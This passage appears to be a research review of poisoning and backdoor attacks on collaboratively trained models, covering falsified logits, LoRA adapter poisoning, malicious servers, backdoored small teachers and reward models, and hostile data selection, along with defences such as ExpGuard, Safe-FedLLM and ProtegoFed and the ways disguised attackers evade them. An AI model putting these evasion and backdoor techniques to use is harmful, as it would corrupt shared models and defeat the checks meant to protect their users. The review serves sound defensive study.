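When clients exchange predictions, an attacker can change the numbers it uploads without altering its private data. Tang, Wu and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024). Fifty clients each held some of the images, the server averaged their predictions, and every client trained on its own labels and on the averages. The attack, FDLA, gives the most likely class the lowest confidence and moves every other class up one place. A picture the model scores as cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and car 0.1 becomes dog 0.7, car 0.2 and cat 0.1, so the false answer is still plausible.

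On photographs of house numbers, the reordering attack lowered average accuracy from 78.7% to 58.2% when 30% of the clients attacked. But cruder methods did similar damage. Uploading random numbers lowered accuracy to 59.9%, and uploading only zeros lowered it to 55.4%.

The average also includes the attackers' own models, which learn from the false predictions. If the honest 70% of clients stayed at 78.7% and the attackers' models fell to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten digits, the average would be 58.1%. That is almost exactly the reported figure, so FDLA may have damaged mainly the clients that used it.

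*Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, measured the honest clients separately, and its results support this suspicion. With 30% of clients using FDLA, honest clients reached 68.5% on the house numbers, slightly more than the 66.5% with no attack. The overall average also hardly fell in this rerun, so the two papers disagree about that average as well as about the honest clients.

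The follow-up's new attack, PCFDLA, keeps the attacker's own model accurate and changes only what the attacker uploads. It gives the second most likely class a large preset value and every other class the negative of that value. On CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, honest clients' accuracy fell from 53.2% to 48.3% when 10% of clients were attackers, and to 32.1% when 30% were. On the house numbers, however, 20% attackers did more harm than 30%.

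Much of the attack's strength probably comes from the size of the numbers the attacker sends. If nine honest clients give the right class a logit of 4 and the runner-up a logit of 2, while one attacker sends −30 and 30, the averages are 0.6 and 4.8, and the runner-up wins. If the server accepted only probabilities, the attacker could send nothing more extreme than 0 and 1. The honest clients' logits convert to about 0.88 and 0.12, so the averages with the attacker included would be 0.79 and 0.21, and the right class would still win easily. In Tang and colleagues' tests, accuracy did fall further as they raised the preset value.

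Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, also combined shuffled logits with enlarged ones and found that this substantially impaired classifiers of handwritten digits. Their defence estimates what an honest client would predict and gives each client less weight the further its upload is from that estimate.

### What a minority can do with valid probabilities

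Limiting clients to valid probabilities removes the crudest attacks. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) works out how much harm clients can still do. In the system it studies, clients label a public set of images with their predicted probabilities, and the server trains its model on the averages. The clients then continue from the server's model.

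They compare this with the usual method, in which clients send their models' weights. One client can then set the average to anything it likes. If four honest clients send values for a weight that add up to 8, and the attacker wants the average of all five to be 10, it sends 42. With predictions, the server trains towards

(1 − α) · H + α · B

where α is the share of malicious clients, H is the honest clients' average prediction and B is the malicious clients' average. Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most √2 in straight-line distance. Roux and colleagues use this to show that the error in the server's gradient is at most √2 · C · α, where C depends on the model and the images but not on what the attackers send. An attacker who sends weights faces no such ceiling.

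In experiments, the jointly trained model collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise instead of weights. When nine of 20 clients sent predictions for a randomly chosen class, accuracy on CINIC-10 fell only from 80.2% to 76.9%.

The attackers can do much more harm by choosing the class better. Suppose all nine put their full weight on the same wrong class, which the honest clients consider almost impossible. The wrong class then gets 9/20, or 0.45, and the right class gets 0.55 times the honest clients' average confidence in it. The attackers therefore win on every image where that confidence is below 0.45/0.55, or about 82%.

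Roux and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the wrong class. Voting for the class that the honest clients thought least likely lowered accuracy to 54.6%. Voting for the class least similar to the predicted one, such as "dog" for every ship, lowered it to 45.9%. These votes probably do more damage than random ones because they follow a pattern that the server's model can learn.

Most of the assumptions favour the attackers. They are nearly half of the clients, they can coordinate, and they see every honest prediction before sending their own. Roux and colleagues also gave them a separate, already trained model to measure which classes are similar, which the researchers call unrealistic but use to find out how bad the attack could get. Two other assumptions help the server. It can recognise each client from one round to the next, and all the clients have similar data.

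### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation means combining contributions in a way that limits the influence of a bad minority. The simplest version replaces the mean with the median. Suppose there are two classes, so the right one wins if its combined score is above 0.5. There are three honest clients, and two malicious ones that give the right class 0:

| Honest clients' scores for the right class | Mean of all five | Median of all five |
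|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.8, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the attackers defeat the mean but not the median. In the second row they defeat both, although the honest clients' average of 0.6 would have given the right answer. As long as honest clients are in the majority, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest scores. The attackers can push it towards the low end, so it is only as good as the less reliable honest clients. The more the honest clients disagree, the less protection the median gives.

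With more than two classes, taking the median for each class separately may not produce valid probabilities. If three clients are each certain of a different class, the median for every class is 0. Roux and colleagues therefore tested the geometric median, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions. They also developed a defence, ExpGuard, which keeps a record of each client.

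In every round, ExpGuard gives each client an outlier score, σ, based on its predictions for the whole public dataset. In the best-performing version, the server finds the direction in which the clients' predictions differ most and measures how far each client is from the others along that direction. The server then multiplies each client's weight by e^(−σ). Suppose an honest client scores 0.2 in every round and a malicious one scores 1.2. After one round the malicious client has 37% of the honest client's weight, after three rounds 5%, and after ten rounds less than 0.005%.

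The table shows accuracy on CINIC-10 with nine malicious clients out of 20. With honest clients only, it was 80.2%.

| The class the attackers vote for | Mean | Geometric median | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.9% | 79.3% | 78.8% |
| Least likely | 54.6% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Least similar | 45.9% | 71.2% | 79.2% |

ExpGuard works so well here partly because these attackers don't try to hide. Roux and colleagues therefore also designed a stealthier attack, in which the attackers send only predictions within the range of the honest clients' predictions. Under this limit, the most harmful prediction is always an exact copy of one from an honest client, so for each image the attackers all copy the honest client whose prediction is most misleading. No test on a single image could reject the copied prediction, because an honest client made the same one.

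Disguised attackers lowered ExpGuard's accuracy to about 73% on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they lowered it to 46.4%, from 66.8% when every client was honest. The plain mean did slightly better against disguised attackers but much worse against open ones. A server doesn't know in advance which kind it will face, so ExpGuard is still the safer choice.

The disguise depends on copying mistakes that honest clients make, and the clients in these experiments had similar data. Hospitals or companies that train together usually have different data, which is why they want to cooperate. Their honest predictions would differ more, so a disguised attacker would have more to copy, and an unusual but honest client would look like an attacker.

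### From image classes to words

These attacks and defences date from 2024, and the models in the experiments sorted images into at most 100 classes. Work on language models, such as the study by Mansurov and colleagues described earlier, has since confirmed that false logits can implant a hidden behaviour. But the students in that study had a single teacher, whereas in joint training the honest clients' logits would work against the false ones.

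An attacker can also hide manipulation more easily in a language model's predictions than in an image classifier's. An image classifier makes one prediction per picture, but a language model makes one for every token, each over a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A client could send honest logits almost everywhere and change them only in certain contexts. Its average distance from the other clients, which ExpGuard and similar defences measure, would then be small.

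Some systems select among clients' predictions instead of averaging them. For each public example, FedMKT uses the logits from whichever client reports the lowest loss, so a malicious client could get its logits chosen by reporting a falsely low loss. Taking a median doesn't protect against this because the server uses only one client's logits for each example.

### Two harmless matrices with a harmful product

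Language-model clients often exchange LoRA adapters instead of predictions. To save effort, many servers average the two thin matrices, A and B, separately across clients and then multiply the averages. In January 2026, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, pointed out a gap in this procedure. The server checks A and B separately, but only their product affects the model. The smallest possible example has one number in each matrix:

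| | A | B | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Client 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate averages | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model changes even though neither client proposes a change. Multiplying the average A by the average B combines every client's A with every client's B. With ten clients, 90 of the 100 combinations pair matrices from different clients. No client submitted those 90 products, and the server never checked them. This also happens when all clients are honest, but then it is only an inaccuracy.

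In Dong and colleagues' attack, gradient assembly poisoning, the attacker first trains an adapter that gives wrong answers to chosen questions. In every round, each malicious client moves its matrices A and B a little closer to that adapter. It keeps both within the range it expects from honest clients, which it estimates from the averages the server sends to everyone. The malicious clients don't need to coordinate.

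The researchers tested the attack on five language models with up to 33 billion parameters. Two of the ten clients were malicious. A limit on the size of each matrix caught none of the malicious updates. FoolsGold, which compares clients' updates with one another over time, caught 1.2%. A third detector, which looks for outliers along the main directions of variation, caught none and wrongly flagged 13.7% of the honest updates.

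The attack was better at hiding than at doing damage. The share of answers with openly malicious content rose from 1.4% to 6.6% in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and from 3.1% to 5.1% in the 33-billion-parameter one. Other measures of quality gave mixed results. The smaller model's rate, about one malicious answer in fifteen, is still a serious problem for users, but the attacker was far from fully controlling either model's answers.

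Dong and colleagues suggest that the server also check the product, which would add some overhead, but they do not report testing this. Checking each client's own product would not be enough in the example above, where both products are 0. The server would have to check the product of the averages, or average the products instead, which gives the correct answer, 0.

However, averaging the products takes a lot of memory and computation because each one is as large as the full weight matrix. The average of ten rank-8 products can also have a rank of up to 80, so it may not fit into an adapter of the original size.

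Defences that check a client's whole update can also fail. *ShadeEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes a jointly trained language model's answers on chosen topics. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on average against eight robust aggregation rules, and the model still followed instructions accurately. Robust aggregation limits how far an unusual contribution can move the combined model, but changing the answers on a few topics may not require moving it far. If accuracy looked normal and no updates were outliers, the server's operator would have little reason to suspect an attack.

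### Recognising harmful training from an adapter

General outlier tests assume only that bad contributions look different from good ones. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) have the server check for the specific changes that harmful data produces. Before joint training begins, they train adapters on harmless and harmful data and record how the B matrices in the model's first layer change. They then train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two kinds of change apart. During joint training, the probe estimates the probability that each client's update is malicious, and the server reduces that client's weight accordingly.

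The defence has three versions. The step-level version evaluates every step of a client's local training and keeps a running count. The client-level version evaluates only the final update in each round. The shadow-level version gives each client a second adapter, which always starts from the same point and does not affect the shared model. The probe evaluates how this adapter changes.

In the main test, three of ten clients trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on harmful answers. The researchers then sent harmful requests to the shared model and gave it two safety scores, one from searching its answers for telltale phrases and one from using a language model as a judge. Higher scores mean the model is safer.

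| Training | Phrase search | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| Three malicious clients, no defence | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 20.6 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step level | 88.9 | 76.4 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client level | 84.4 | 66.0 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 91.9 | 77.1 |

Multi-Krum, a robust aggregation rule that keeps the updates closest to one another, barely helped, and the six other existing defences in the comparison did no better overall. This may be partly because the server used only three randomly chosen clients in each round. With three malicious clients among ten, a random group of three has a malicious majority 18% of the time, and a rule that favours the majority's updates then favours the attackers' updates. Safe-FedLLM can skip a round if most of its clients look malicious.

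The shadow-level version restored the model to the safety it would have had without attackers, even when half the clients were malicious. It added only about 3% to the training time but doubled the memory required.

Tao and colleagues name several limits. The clients' adapters must start from the same random numbers as the adapters used to train the probe, which is hard to guarantee in practice. A probe trained for one base model may work poorly on another. Honest updates also change as the shared model changes over many rounds, which makes the probe less accurate. The step-level and client-level versions therefore stop updating their judgements after the first 20 of 100 rounds, so a client that behaved well until then and later turned malicious would keep its full weight.

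The shadow-level version avoids this drift, but it relies on each client to run its own shadow adapter. In the experiments, malicious clients trained both adapters on the same harmful data, but a client with modified software could train the shadow adapter on harmless data and the real one on harmful data. The server would then inspect the harmless adapter and merge the harmful one. To rule this out, the server would need proof that both adapters were trained on the same data.

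### Honest clients with poisoned data

A client can also damage the shared model without knowing it. Companies collect training examples from users and outside suppliers, any of whom may plant a backdoor. If the suppliers serve many companies, every client may end up with some poisoned data. Methods that look for a malicious minority of clients then fail, because all the clients' updates contain the same backdoor.

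In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the case where every client holds some poisoned examples. The hidden behaviour was to end an answer by directing the user to a malicious link. It began to appear in the shared model when about 2% of each client's examples were poisoned, and was pronounced at about 10%. They then divided four question-answering datasets evenly among 25 clients, poisoned 10% of each client's examples, and tried four kinds of trigger. When the clients' updates were combined by taking their median, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and fell below 10% in only two.

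Their defence cleans each client's data before joint training begins, without the data leaving the client:

1. For every example, the client computes the gradient on one adapter matrix in the model's last layer, which shows how the example would change the model.
2. It separates this gradient into slow and fast variations, much as audio software separates bass from treble. A backdoor sends many different inputs to a single output. Networks learn such a simple rule early, and it shows mainly in the slow variations.
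3. The client sorts its examples into clusters and sends the server the centre of the largest one.
4. The server clusters the centres from all clients, averages those in the largest cluster and sends the result to everyone. This corrects clients whose own largest cluster is poisoned.
5. Each client adds the server's point to its data, sorts the examples again and keeps only those in the same cluster as that point.

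The exchange with the server greatly improves detection. In an earlier test with ten clients, when each client applied an existing method on its own, the method found as little as 47% of the poisoned examples, because no client had enough data to form reliable clusters. ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100%, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all 16 combinations. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

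In the worst case, the method missed 8% of the poisoned examples. Poisoned examples had made up 10% of the data, so less than 1% of the remaining examples were poisoned, which is below the level at which the backdoor had begun to appear. In the same case, about a quarter of the examples the method removed were clean, a significant loss for a client with little data.

All four attacks in these tests ended with the same sentence, which is the kind of simple rule the method looks for. A hidden bias like the one in Phantom Transfer is spread over many different answers with no common output, so it might not form a separate cluster. Also, nearly all the examples in that experiment were poisoned, so the largest cluster would have been the wrong one to keep.

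ProtegoFed assumes that clients are honest but may hold poisoned data, so it doesn't protect against a client that skips the data cleaning. Safe-FedLLM instead looks for clients whose updates resemble harmful training. Zhao and colleagues combined ProtegoFed with an existing filter for malicious clients and report that the two can work together. Both ProtegoFed and Safe-FedLLM rely on an honest server.

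### When the server is the attacker

A malicious client has to outweigh the honest ones, but a server can replace the combined result. Every client then receives the corrupted version and has nothing to compare it with, since it knows only its own contribution. Clients could compare what they received, which would expose a server that sends different versions to different clients, but not one that sends everyone the same corrupted version.

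When clients exchange predictions, the server can return arbitrary ones. Clients that also train on their own labels have some protection if those labels are given enough weight. In the worked example at the start, the labels needed more than two thirds of the weight to override a corrupted teacher. A client's labels also cover only its own kind of data, so they would not correct a false answer on a subject outside that data.

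A server can also do harm before the first round of training. Small clients often have too little data to start from, so the server may use a large model to write practice examples for them. If that model has a backdoor, or its owner has altered it, every client starts by learning the same hidden behaviour and then reports it back without any malicious intent. Robust aggregation methods such as the median can't remove the behaviour because all the clients share it, and their agreement makes it look legitimate. The same problem arises in Zhao and colleagues' work, where the clients got their poisoned examples from data suppliers rather than from a large model.

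A server can corrupt adapters just as easily. After averaging the clients' adapters, it could briefly train the result on examples that advertise a product when a certain subject comes up, then send it to the clients as if it were the ordinary average. Chaudhari and colleagues' results suggest a few dozen such examples might be enough. Later training on the clients' private data might weaken the behaviour, but the server could restore it in every round.

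Clients would have trouble proving that the server tampered with the adapter it sent them. The adapter they receive always differs from the one they sent, because it contains everyone else's changes. An auditor with all the original adapters could recompute the average and compare it with what the server sent out, but the auditor would then see every client's contribution.

A dishonest server could use a defence against poisoning to attack the model. In ProtegoFed, each client keeps the examples that cluster with the point it receives from the server. If the server sent a point from the poisoned cluster, the clients would delete their clean data and train on the poisoned examples. A client would notice if it lost most of its data, but might not if a large share of its examples were poisoned to begin with. With ExpGuard or Safe-FedLLM, the server could assign an honest client a weight near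 zero, and the client would not see why its data no longer affected the model.

### Hiding the evidence along with the data

Clients have good reason not to show the server their individual contributions. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct private training examples from a client's gradients or weights. Secure aggregation solves this by letting the server learn only the total. Suppose three clients want to submit the numbers 2, 3 and 10. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

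| | True value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 2 | + 7 + 4 | 13 |
| Client 2 | 3 | − 7 + 9 | 5 |
| Client 3 | 10 | − 4 − 9 | −3 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct total of 15 and average of 5, but it can't tell that one client's value was 10. The median of the true values is 3, but the server can't compute it, and the median of the masked values is meaningless. Real systems use much larger random numbers so that the server can't infer anything about the true values from the masked ones.

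The same masks disable most of the defences described above. The geometric median and ExpGuard need each client's predictions, and the probe in Safe-FedLLM needs each client's adapter. Masking also makes the problem with separate averages harder to fix, because the server learns only the totals of the A and B matrices and can't multiply each client's A by that client's B. It can still check the product of the averages, but if that product looks wrong, it can't tell which clients are responsible.

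Clients could attach a cryptographic proof that their hidden update stays within a size limit. This would stop a client from sending 42 to move an average to 10, but it wouldn't stop gradient assembly poisoning, which is designed to stay within such limits. Cleaning the data on the client fits better with secure aggregation because it happens before there is an update to hide. ProtegoFed still requires each client to send the server one cluster centre. Zhao and colleagues chose the centre because it doesn't correspond to any real example, but it still reveals something about the client's data.

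A compromise is to mask contributions within small groups and let the server compare the groups' totals. With 20 clients in five groups of four, the server can take the median of five totals without seeing any single client's update. But one attacker can spoil a group's total, so three attackers (15% of the clients) in different groups would control a majority of the totals. With ten groups of two, it would take six attackers, but each total would reveal much more about the group's two clients.

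## Can a small model that labels, scores or selects data mislead a larger one?

In federated training, many small models each have limited influence on the large one. A developer can give a single small model much more influence by letting it label the large model's training examples, score its answers or choose its data. The large model may know more about the task than the small one, which gives it some protection against bad supervision.

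### How a student can outperform its supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained small models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on correct answers, had them label new examples, and fine-tuned larger models on those labels. The larger models almost always became more accurate than the small models that had labeled their data. The researchers' explanation is that a large model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do.

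They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student trained on weak labels − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

In one experiment, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labelled photographs to train a newer network. The newer network reached 64.2% accuracy with these labels and 74.9% with correct ones. Training on the old classifier's labels therefore closed about 42% of the gap between the old classifier's accuracy and what the newer network achieved with correct labels (7.6 of 18.3 points).

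On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the job of the reward models discussed below. Students also picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data.

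### The same number of errors in different places

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of errors matters. They flipped enough correct labels to match a small model's error rate. In one set they flipped labels at random, and in others those of the longest or the shortest questions. They made two more sets using a large model trained on correct labels, flipping the labels of the questions it was least sure of in one and those it most confidently got right in the other.

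All the sets had the same error rate, but the students' results varied widely. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training and did not learn the errors. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned those errors quickly.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong, so the labels are 80% accurate however the errors are distributed. If the errors are random, about four in five labels are right on every topic, and a student model that learns the usual answer to each kind of question can get nearly everything right. If the 200 errors cover every question about one medicine, the student is trained on no correct labels about that medicine.

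*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains this mathematically for linear students, such as a simple classifier trained on top of a frozen network. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, so the exact result does not apply there.

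A small model that has not been tampered with makes mistakes on examples that are too hard for it, but an attacker can choose where the mistakes occur. An attacker should therefore do more damage at the same error rate by making the mistakes follow a simple pattern, such as approving all code that uses a certain library. This is an inference, and the closest test is the set that flipped the large model's most confident correct answers, which was not designed to teach the student any particular behaviour.

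There is little direct evidence on deliberately hostile weak supervisors, and later research has mostly studied honest ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors with systematic biases, which can arise by accident, for example when medical labels favour certain groups of patients. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the larger student models often did worse than their supervisors when the data changed between training and use. A large model's greater ability therefore does not reliably protect it, even when nobody is attacking it.

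### A backdoor from a small teacher

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, used a small poisoned teacher to plant a backdoor in larger students. The teacher was BERT, an older language model with at most a few hundred million parameters, while the students had between 1.3 and 8 billion. The students mainly classified text, such as film reviews, and the trigger made them choose the class the attacker had chosen.

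The students trained LoRA adapters on data that included examples with the trigger. Their loss had three parts:

loss = α · CE + β · D + γ · F

CE is the cross-entropy with the labels. The distillation term D is the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits. The feature-alignment term F is the squared distance between the two models' final internal activations, after an added layer converts the teacher's activations to the student's size. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts.

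The table shows attack success rates on film reviews, averaged over four students.

| Kind of trigger | Without the small teacher | With the small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 35.9% | 94.4% |
| Inserted sentence | 49.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentence structure | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| Wording of the prompt | 65.3% | 98.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by less than two points. In the 1.3-billion-parameter student, the rare-character trigger worked 15.7% of the time when training used cross-entropy alone. Adding feature alignment did not raise the rate (14.1%). Adding distillation instead raised it to 72.3%, and adding both raised it to 94.9%.

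The small teacher mainly makes up for the adapter's limited capacity. When the attacker trained all of that student's weights on the poisoned data, the same trigger worked 99.2% of the time without a teacher.

The experiment assumes that the victim has outsourced training to the attacker, who therefore controls the teacher, the student's training data and the student's loss function. It does not show that a small model's outputs alone can corrupt a large model. The attacker would have far less influence if a developer only collected the small model's labels for clean text.

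### Small models that score answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. It then scores the answers of another model, often a larger one, which trains to earn higher scores. If the larger model tries both refusing a harmful request and complying with it, a clean reward model might score the refusal 0.9 and the compliance 0.1. A backdoored one gives the same scores unless the prompt contains the trigger, in which case it reverses them. The larger model writes both answers itself, so the attacker doesn't have to supply harmful text for it to copy. But some of the training prompts must contain the trigger, or the reward model will never reverse its scores during training.

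Researchers have shown that, in principle, a small model that scores data can mislead a larger one. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a few poisoned examples can link a trigger to false rewards, and how later training builds that link into the language model. According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Rando and Tramèr tampered with human feedback so that the finished model behaved maliciously when it encountered a particular word. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes another attack, BadGPT, in which the reward model gave high scores to the wrong sentiment when the trigger was present.

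These attacks are evidence about corrupted reward models in general, but they do not show how much smaller than its student a reward model can be and still mislead it. A backdoor that appears after reinforcement learning can also come from the training data rather than a corrupt scorer. *Backdoors in RLVR* planted one through the data in a system that checked answers automatically and had no reward model.

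Even an accurate scorer can reinforce a bad habit. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) first used poisoned examples to teach models to consult an oracle, an outside model that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the success rate to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on others, because the oracle gave correct answers and correct answers earned rewards. The oracle's replies also made the models prefer certain brands, and these preferences remained when the models no longer consulted it.

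### Small models that choose the data

There is better evidence that a small model can mislead larger ones by selecting their data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested a method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It starts with existing pairs of answers, A and B, where A is the preferred one. A small model scores each pair by how much a hidden instruction s increases its own preference for A:

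score = [log p(A | s) − log p(B | s)] − [log p(A) − log p(B)]

If the model favours A by 0.5 without the instruction and by 2.0 with it, the pair scores 1.5. The method adjusts the scores for length and keeps the highest-scoring pairs.

Hu and colleagues had a model with 1 billion parameters select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, once under an instruction to flatter users and once under an instruction to be malicious. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the corresponding trait in the small model and in four others, including models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Randomly selected pairs had less effect. The small model had not written or changed any of the data, so checking individual answers for tampering would have found nothing.

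The researchers also developed a method to detect such selection. It searches for an instruction that, given to the student before training, makes it fit the dataset better. For almost every student, at least one of three searches produced text that pointed to the hidden trait, while searches on random data almost always produced generic instructions. The researchers tested the method only on datasets built to have this effect.

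Someone who supplies data can also manipulate the results of a selector that hasn't been tampered with. In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe a supplier who writes several versions of each harmful example, scores them with a copy of the selector and submits the version with the highest score. In their main tests, about 10% of the examples in the pool were harmful, and the selector kept the top 15% of the pool.

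One selector, IFD, tends to select examples that are difficult for a model. It kept about 18% of the ordinary harmful examples, but about 91% of those the supplier had optimised. Harmful examples then made up more than half of the selected data, and the trained model refused 94% of harmless test requests, compared with none before. In another test, a 14-billion-parameter model scored data for a 32-billion-parameter one. The selector kept essentially every example of insecure code, and the larger model wrote insecure code in up to 56 of 90 tests.

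When Ren and colleagues used larger scoring models on a set of false facts, the selected data contained even more of the poison, so the selector's small size was not the main weakness. Selectors also differed in which poison they let through. DEITA, which scores quality, let through the insecure code but not the examples that taught refusal, while IFD did the reverse.

A quality filter can still stop attackers who don't prepare for it. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a small quality classifier rated every poisoned example as low quality. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) found that selection removed many openly harmful examples, but that examples optimised for quality could survive and weaken a model's safety training.

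### Trusted labels and second opinions

A developer can check a sample of the small model's labels against trusted answers, but a random sample may not reveal a targeted attack. Suppose the small model normally gets 20% of labels wrong, and an attacker makes every label wrong on a topic that covers 2.5% of the data. The overall error rate rises to only 22%. In a sample of 500 labels, the developer would find about 110 errors instead of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. If the developer checked 50 labels from the affected topic, they would find 50 errors instead of about 10, but they would have to think to check that topic.

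Trusted labels can also be used to train a filter. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They trained this filter on one set of general knowledge questions with known answers, then applied it to other sets. The table shows the students' average accuracy with OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion) as supervisors.

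| Student | No training | Random weak labels | Two supervisors agree | Trust filter | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

The filter nearly matched training on correct labels, although it worked less well when the format of the task changed. But the supervisors had not been trained to mislead. An attacker who controls the small model also controls the activations that the filter uses, and might train the model to produce false labels that look trustworthy. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that filtering out wrong labels can also remove the hard questions, which leaves the student weaker on them.

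Keeping only the labels that two supervisors agreed on helped the OLMo students but slightly hurt the Qwen students. Jeon and colleagues instead learned how much weight to give each of several supervisors while the student trained. Their method gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors.

Adding a second selector worked well against Ren and colleagues' dishonest supplier. Their defence pairs the original selector with the one that disagrees with it most, and judges each example by the worse of its two rankings. This reduced insecure code from 56 of 90 tests to none and the harm from false facts by 75%, while keeping roughly 90% to 96% of the valuable clean examples that the original selector had chosen. The supplier did little better when it knew both selectors and chose its examples accordingly, but the researchers did not let it write new examples aimed at both.

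Agreement between supervisors is weak evidence that their labels are correct if they share a fault. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical answers to every question, but the correct answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. The developer cannot determine which situation applies from any amount of unlabelled data, so some trusted labels are necessary. These are most useful for testing both the student and the supervisor, because the student may filter out some errors and learn others.

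### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

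One way to limit the harm from a supervisor's wrong labels is to train the student on its own preferred answer as well as the supervisor's label. Suppose the student's answer gets 60% of the weight and the supervisor's label gets 40%. If the student answers yes and the label is no, training pulls the student's probability of yes towards 0.6, so it continues to answer yes. This protects the student when the label is wrong, but it also preserves the student's mistake when the label is right.

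A student could therefore reject correct supervision about a recent event, or a safety rule that conflicts with its earlier training. This method could also preserve a backdoor or strong bias that the student already has. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the method sometimes reduced accuracy, for example when the student and supervisor were similar in size.

The confidence method also offers little protection when the supervisor's answers are very easy to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this by adding the supervisor's answer to the text of each question. On average, students recovered 0.2% of the gap with ordinary training and 4.6% with the confidence method. An attacker could also choose subjects on which the student's own predictions are uncertain, such as the quality of a made-up shop.

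## Can one model corrupt another's answer while they generate it together?

In the exchanges described so far, one model trains on what another sends it, and any corruption ends up in its weights. Two models can also write a single answer together without any training. In that case, a corrupted model affects only the answers it helps write. How much it can change them depends mostly on whether the large model checks each contribution against its own predictions.

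### How speculative decoding works

A language model normally has to run once for every token it writes. A large model spends much of each run moving its weights from memory to the processor, so it can check five tokens in one run almost as quickly as it can write one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by pairing a small draft model with a large target model. A round goes like this:

1. The draft model writes a few tokens, often five, and records the probabilities q from which it drew them.
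2. The target model runs once over the whole draft and computes its own probabilities p at each position.
3. Working from left to right, the target accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q). It always accepts a token that it considers at least as likely as the draft model did.
4. At the first rejection, the target discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement. For every token in the vocabulary it subtracts q from p, sets negative results to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
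5. If the target accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token of its own.

The output follows the target model's own probabilities exactly. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof. If the draft model proposes a token with probability q and the target gives it probability p, the target accepts the proposal with probability min(1, p/q), so the token gets through with probability min(p, q). The replacement step then adds p − q when p is larger than q, which brings the total to p.

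### A hostile draft model

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. A hostile draft model pushes A, while the target strongly favours B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model's probability, q | 0.9 | 0.1 |
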